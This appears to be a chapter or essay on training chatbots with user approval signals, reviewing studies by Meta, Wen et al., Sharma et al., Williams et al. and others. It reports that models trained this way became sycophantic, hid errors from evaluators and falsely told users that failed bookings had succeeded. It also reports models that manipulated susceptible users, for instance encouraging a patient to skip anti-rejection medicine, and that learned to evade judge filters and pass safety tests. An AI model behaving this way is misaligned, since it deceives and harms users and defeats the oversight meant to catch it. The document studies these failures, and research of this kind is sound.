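Chatbot users can react to a reply with a heart without checking whether it is correct, whereas programmers can run suggested code before deciding whether to keep it. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was correlated with retention. When the share of replies with hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. But people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, and 10 percentage points is a very large difference for such a rare reaction.

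The researchers trained their reward model for hearts on a million replies, 100,000 of which had a heart. Each reply came with up to ten of the conversation turns before it. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues then used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in A/B tests. They conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction and that the reward model can help decide which versions to release.

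The correlation supports using the model to forecast hearts. It doesn't show that the replies with hearts were more useful or more accurate, and the researchers found that the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. They thought the model was likely to be useful only for tone and style. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show how accurate the forecasts would remain once a policy started to optimise them.

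To find out, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and then trained on one selected by its reward scores, with a penalty for drift. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and hearts, each on its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

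| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, the moderate version 110 and the aggressive version 128. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person can send many. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

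The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scale is accurate, a drop of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. These results contradict the introduction's claim that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

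The signal conflicts with safety partly because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. As a result, the reward model sometimes penalised refusals. Filtering out such examples made little difference, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Both trained versions also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If the brother thanked the chatbot for the toast and put a heart on its last message, "Have a wonderful wedding!", the data would record a heart for the farewell and none for the toast.

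A policy can produce the farewell without the good conversation that normally comes before it. In one example, the version with the higher predicted chance of a heart answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

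Han and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts. The version with a moderate weight didn't repeat its goodbyes, but it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, so reducing the weight did not remove the cause. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in response to a greeting.

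### When reward scores rise and engagement falls

Meta's role-playing chatbots are meant to entertain, so Nie and colleagues made engagement the goal. They measure it in two ways:

breadth = average share of the test's periods in which a person was active

depth = total use / number of people who were active at all

A version that drove away casual users could raise depth, because the remaining enthusiasts use the product more, but it would lower breadth. The team therefore needs both numbers. The paper doesn't specify what unit of use it counts when measuring depth.

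CharacterFlywheel produced 15 versions starting in January 2024, eight of them after the public launch that July. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the project's gains came from image features rather than better replies. Adding image generation in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting the characters decide when to send a picture contributed to a further 2.1% in version 10.

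The characters also followed their instructions more closely, with the share of replies that violated them falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Other skills declined. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on. That may be an acceptable loss for a chatbot that plays characters. A more serious limitation is that the A/B tests measure only how much people used the product, although the paper describes it as being for entertainment, social connection and well-being.

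Engagement accumulates over many conversations, so a trainer can't calculate how to change one reply to increase it. The team's main reward came instead from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted users' reactions, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.

These rewards did not reliably predict actual engagement for version 12. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On prompts from internal testers' conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly but couldn't evaluate reliably.

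Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, though, because version 11 was one of the most successful versions.

Since then, the team has treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. It also checks whether results differ between users' and testers' conversations. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and increased engagement again. The exact threshold is based on one clear failure, so it may not suit another product. Comparing results on two sets of prompts seems more widely useful, since a real improvement should usually appear in both.

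Like Cursor, Meta also got better results by collecting data from a model close to the one it was training. Reward models predicted annotators' choices in later batches of existing conversations with only about 56% to 62% accuracy, but their accuracy on a batch was 72% to 74% once their training included it. In another A/B test, training the policy on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on older prompts.

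### Four biases in users' reactions

In a small study, the predictors of continued conversations and thumbs-ups largely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. But their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, even though version 12 had lost depth. Nie and colleagues identified four biases that made these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. Composer had the opposite problem because its reward favoured questions too strongly. Another problem is the ending bias that taught Meta AI to say goodbye. People tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team compares this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

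The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies with the type of conversation, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the type without judging the reply. Predictors also give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, so a mediocre reply to a happy user can get a high score.

Some of these biases do more damage in training than others. A bonus for the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood largely cancels out when GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. It could still do harm if a reply changed the type of conversation, such as from an ordinary chat to a romantic one. Delayed feedback and the ending bias are more dangerous because they favour some replies to a prompt over others. A policy can immediately raise its score by answering instead of asking a question, or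 by adding a compliment and a goodbye.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team uses predicted reactions only as additional scores when it selects replies for fine-tuning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and the team keeps the best one if its score is high enough. This limits each round to replies that a model already writes. The limit is only a partial safeguard, because Han and colleagues also selected from a few candidates and still got the farewells. Giving the reactions a secondary role and limiting the reward model's win rate probably matter at least as much.

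A policy may pick up a bias even when the reward doesn't favor it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans up the conversation history in its training prompts as well.

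## How approval is won without quality

A model can win approval with needless goodbyes and extra emojis, which do little harm. But it can also win approval for an output that is wrong or leaves the user worse off. This can happen because the person misses an error or likes being agreed with, or because the model changes what the person thinks or does.

Suppose the brother has written his own toast and asks an assistant whether to keep a story about his sister's former boyfriend. The assistant might say the man isn't on the guest list, even though it couldn't open the list, and the brother would be grateful because he can't see that. It might call the story hilarious, which he might enjoy hearing even if he suspects flattery. Or it might persuade him that guests love an awkward story, and he would then judge its later suggestions by that standard. Showing him the guest list would expose the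 false claim but wouldn't prevent the flattery. Asking him for more ratings after he has been persuaded would only record the effect of the persuasion.

### Errors that people do not see

Training on approval removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50 times in 100, makes an obvious mistake 25 times and makes a hidden mistake 25 times. People approve of both the correct answers and the hidden mistakes. If training eliminates the obvious mistakes and the other two grow in proportion, the model ends up with 67 correct answers and 33 hidden mistakes. It is correct more often, but people now miss all of its mistakes instead of half. If the model never answers a question correctly, training has no correct answers to reinforce and only replaces obvious mistakes with hidden ones.

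Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a small Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choices. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs for algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. The researchers used the answer key and the full tests to measure correctness, but not to reward the models.

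For the stories, the researchers trained against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. People's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with another person's verdicts, and 0.49 with true correctness.

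Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
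|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing. On programs, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The model's wrong programs could still pass every test the students wrote. Those programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading.

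For comparison, the researchers trained both models with true correctness as the reward. The models became correct more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs also rose much less than it had with the other rewards. On the stories, this training did not improve the arguments, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who chose between models by approval alone could easily have picked the less accurate one.

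A later review of the code considerably weakens the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all. In the reviewers' own runs, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

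They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell during training. Wen and colleagues had told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is a fair reason to use a reward model that can't check everything, but not to show the model writing the answer only a tenth of the story.

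The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reviewers didn't repeat the programming training or any of the human evaluations, so the rise in errors from 31.3% to 45.7% still stands, though its cause is in some doubt. The reward also came from a weak checker that imitated people's habits, not from a model trained on their approval. Together, the two papers suggest that hidden errors are most likely to spread when a model can't do the task or the reward can't distinguish success from failure. Being right can be the easier way to earn approval when the model has the information it needs.

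### Felt and measured benefit

People can also misjudge how much a tool has helped them over weeks of work, like the 16 developers who felt faster with Cursor but took longer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how METR ran that trial. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude models. The effect of AI was

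*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers had expected tasks to take 24% less time, and they later estimated 20% less, so months of experience had barely changed their belief. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

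METR (2026) no longer found that slowdown in a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to do half of their work without AI and so didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and the published results don't show whether developers have become better at judging how much AI speeds them up.

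METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents estimated at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. But nobody timed the respondents, so the survey can't show how far the typical answer was from the truth.

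Some of the burden falls on people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. A programmer may be satisfied with a suggestion that a colleague then spends the afternoon reviewing. These records can't prove that AI caused the increases. The review also wrongly reports that METR's follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, so its second-hand figures need some caution.

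### Liking to be agreed with

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model rewarded for approval will learn it if people favour agreement even slightly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The older Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure of its answer.

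To see whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢφᵢ )

where φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

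Even a six-point preference for agreement can matter after training. If agreement raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, it adds 0.24 to the answer's score on a Bradley–Terry scale. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. An agreeable answer that the model originally gave 10% of the time would appear 55% of the time. The effect is weaker when agreeing means saying something false, because the same data also favor truthful answers.

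Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant repeated them more often, and its feedback on users' work became more biased towards their opinions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and imitation of example answers probably contributed too.

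The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a convincing endorsement of the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. A model prompted to be sycophantic wrote the endorsements, and the researchers picked the best of 4,096 attempts, so the result measures how badly a reward model can fail rather than how often it does.

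Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before they looked for a bias toward agreement. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
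|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits two of the datasets, but in Chatbot Arena the gap for invalid claims about morals and relationships is larger than the gap for valid facts. Chatbot Arena is also the only one of the three where people vote on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had made the request, and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of differing values. The datasets also differ in their claims and in the models that answered, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of being the user. But it is a reason to expect users to reward flattery more than paid annotators do.

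Replacing people with a model judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO training, small models trained on 20 such rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had selected values likely to cause trouble. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others decreased it.

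In the same researchers' test of 14 newer models, the rate of unwarranted agreement without any user profile ranged from 0.18% to almost 48%. Adding a matching profile raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Training on human preferences therefore does not inevitably produce sycophancy. However, the models were less likely to correct the users who most needed it. On average, they agreed wrongly 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it.

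Agreement can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule, "even numbers". Participants whose guesses were confirmed became 9.5 points more confident on average and found the rule less often. Feedback that contradicted their guesses lowered confidence by 20.6 points. An ordinary GPT model raised it by 5.4 points, close enough to the effect of confirming feedback that the paper treats the two as equivalent.

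### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified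 the shift. The account includes no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

Changes that pass separate tests could fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and signals that favour agreement score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total score once those signals make up more than 37.5% of the total weight. A change that gives them 20% would look harmless alone, but two such changes would give them 40%, enough for the flattering answer to win.

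Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

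The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says the results it looks at in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn more thumbs-up ratings would likely get more of them whether or not its answers had improved.

### Changing the person who gives the feedback

A model can also earn approval by changing the person's beliefs or actions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users played by another language model.

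Each round of training began with conversations between the users and the current model. The researchers used the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only examples labelled good or bad, much like thumbs ratings, rather than two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped improving.

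The four settings involve all three ways of winning approval. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking heroin before an important night at work. In political conversations, they wanted agreement. When users asked for help with a booking, the tool failed, but they couldn't see the error message. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky. If the model talked them into it, they had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

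Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting, although the model had started with safety training. It endorsed drug use and violent politics, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine was probably fine. The patient skipped the dose, felt liberated and thanked the model.

Most people wouldn't reward encouragement to take heroin, so the researchers tried the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible. The model received a summary of each user's earlier conversations, which revealed their character. After training, it behaved well with nearly everyone and harmfully with the 2%. It encouraged a chef described as independent to explore the causes of his anger. When the same chef's history described him as gullible, the model told him his wife should be more submissive.

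Such a small group is enough because a model that can identify its members gets a higher reward by targeting them. Suppose susceptible users, 2% of the total, give 1 for encouragement and 0 for candour, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that can't tell them apart averages 0.98 if it is always candid and 0.02 if it always encourages, so it learns candour. A model that can tell them apart gets 1 every time by encouraging the susceptible users and being candid with everyone else. Ratings from the other 98% don't discourage this, because those users never see the harmful replies. A model has less opportunity to target paid annotators, because it usually has no information about who will rate its reply.

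### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. The safety examples probably taught it to refuse familiar kinds of harmful request, while the ratings kept rewarding it for encouraging the susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on those tests were no different from before training.

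The researchers then had GPT-4o Mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. But the model still learned from borderline conversations that the judge had let through, and later produced clearly harmful replies. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned another way to avoid giving an unpopular error message. One user wanted a film festival pass and mentioned a worry about subtitles. When the tool failed, the model didn't mention this and suggested watching a shorter film first.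 The judge had trouble spotting this behaviour because it resembles ordinary advice.

### How much the simulated users prove

No real person gave any of these ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. But it does show that quite simple training is enough to teach the model to exploit such users, if they exist and the model can recognise them.

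Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users are susceptible, and that it would be expensive and possibly unethical to repeat the training on vulnerable people. ChatGPT's scale supports the first point. It had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update. If 2% of them were susceptible and 1% of those left one rating a week, a trainer would receive 100,000 ratings from susceptible users each week. Whether those ratings would train a model to target people also depends on the other rewards and on what information the model has about each user.

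The paper on simulated users also cites Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people. A review co-written by Carroll, one of the paper's joint first authors, has since weakened that support. The reviewers still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how far ordinary training on annotators' judgments leads models to do so.

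Newer evidence supports part of the simulation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which assistants argued for assigned answers, some of them false. Participants were no more likely to accept the true answers than the false ones, and assistants with a record of being helpful persuaded them more than unhelpful ones did. A chatbot that real people have learned to trust can therefore talk them into errors. But because the false answers were assigned, the study doesn't show whether training on ratings would lead a model to argue for them.

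### What developers can do about it

Developers can combine approval with other signals, but this corrects a fault only if one of those signals detects it. OpenAI already used several rewards when its update failed, and a reward for correct answers would not have stopped the model from praising a bad business plan. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers from the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the start of each conversation it scored.

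*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a way to use a flawed signal without fully trusting it. The model is trained with labels showing how strict its evaluator is, and at test time the researchers ask for behaviour suited to a strict evaluator. This reduced unwarranted agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, while shuffled labels did not reduce it. The model learned to use the labels in only six of nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

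Another option is to give people more information and more time. The false bookings earned good ratings only because users couldn't see the error message, so showing it to them would remove most of the reward for lying. More explanation from the model isn't always an improvement, though. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

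The AI in that study was right half the time. When people saw only explanations supporting its answer, they accepted more answers, and the rate of false trust was very high. The rate was lowest when people saw the case for and against each answer. Extra time helps only if people can use it to find the error, and the students in Wen and colleagues' study had already used more than nine of their ten minutes per program. Some consequences also take weeks to appear, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

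OpenAI also committed to blocking model launches over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. Under this launch policy, the testers' doubts about GPT-4o could have been enough to delay the update.

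Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled by the same errors as everyone else. Developers can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If a model treats 2% of users badly, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no examples. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged outputs from the conversations used in training, because a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. For the chef, that would mean reading what the model said to him when his history described him as gullible.

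## Satisfaction in the moment and judgment later

After its failed update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Most of the signals described so far reach the developer within minutes or hours of an output. The brother might be pleased with his toast when he copies it on Thursday, embarrassed by it on Saturday night, and glad of it a year later because his sister still quotes it. All three reactions are honest, but a trainer who records only that he copied the toast captures only the first.

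His answer could change because he learned something, such as that nobody laughed. It could also change because the novelty wore off, because he had copied the toast on an impulse that was gone an hour later, or because months of using the assistant had changed what he wants from a toast. Asking him again later would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

### Two selves and one stream of choices

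In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. If the host refills the bowl, the guest will eat those chips too, and may wish the host hadn't refilled it. A guest who had finished a bowl of salad would probably welcome a refill. The host can't tell the two cases apart just by seeing that the bowl is empty.

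Their model divides someone scrolling through a feed into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, with probability *p*, the impulsive self is tempted and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item, but after each one there is a probability of 1 − *q* that it has had enough and will get nothing from the rest. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

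A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, and the second is an overrun that continues only while each new item tempts the impulsive self. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self receives the benefit and also decides whether to open the app. It doesn't open the app if it expects the benefit to be negative.

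Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more tempting without making it any better:

| Chance that an item tempts (*p*) | Overrun | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 items | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

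A developer who tracks session length sees steady improvement until one more step in the same direction drives the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the user gets no benefit from the longest possible session, which here has 15 items.

Better content can lengthen sessions too. If *q* rose to about 0.92 and nothing tempted the impulsive self, the reflective self would want 13 items and gain 6.5 from them. Session length therefore can't distinguish a 13-item session worth 2 from one worth 6.5. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes their behavior shows what they want.

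Tempting items are sometimes also more valuable, so temptation isn't always bad. If *v* were 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6 as *p* went from 0 to 0.5, then fall to 4.2 at 0.8. A developer would need to know where the product was on that curve.

The model is theoretical and describes feeds, and it doesn't show how often real chatbots keep people chatting after they would like to stop. A role-playing character that ends each reply on a cliffhanger could plausibly do this.

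### Liking and wanting

Psychologists separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a friendly chatbot can have this effect.

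The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity in chosen amounts while it writes. Adding it made Llama 3.1 70B joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show a friendly interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They made five versions, from coldest to warmest, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 adults in Britain, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

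In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. A trainer who collected ratings in the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Training on later ratings would still have rewarded warmth, but less.

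Meanwhile, people with warm versions grew more attached. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. But sadness rose among users of every version, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose their daily access, so some of the rise may reflect the end of the study more than the model's behaviour.

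Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individuals came to want the model more while liking it less. That is close to the 25% expected by chance if each person's liking and wanting moved independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, it was one more for every 11.

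A month with a warm version made no measurable difference to emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but that effect faded. Those who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with the single-conversation group, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, so the emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so that comparison is weak.

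The warmest version put people off, while a moderately warm one was the most appealing and also produced the most attachment. A developer who adjusted warmth to maximise approval could therefore maximise attachment without intending to.

### Approval before and after regret

Those participants talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen to use Anthropic's Claude on their own. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

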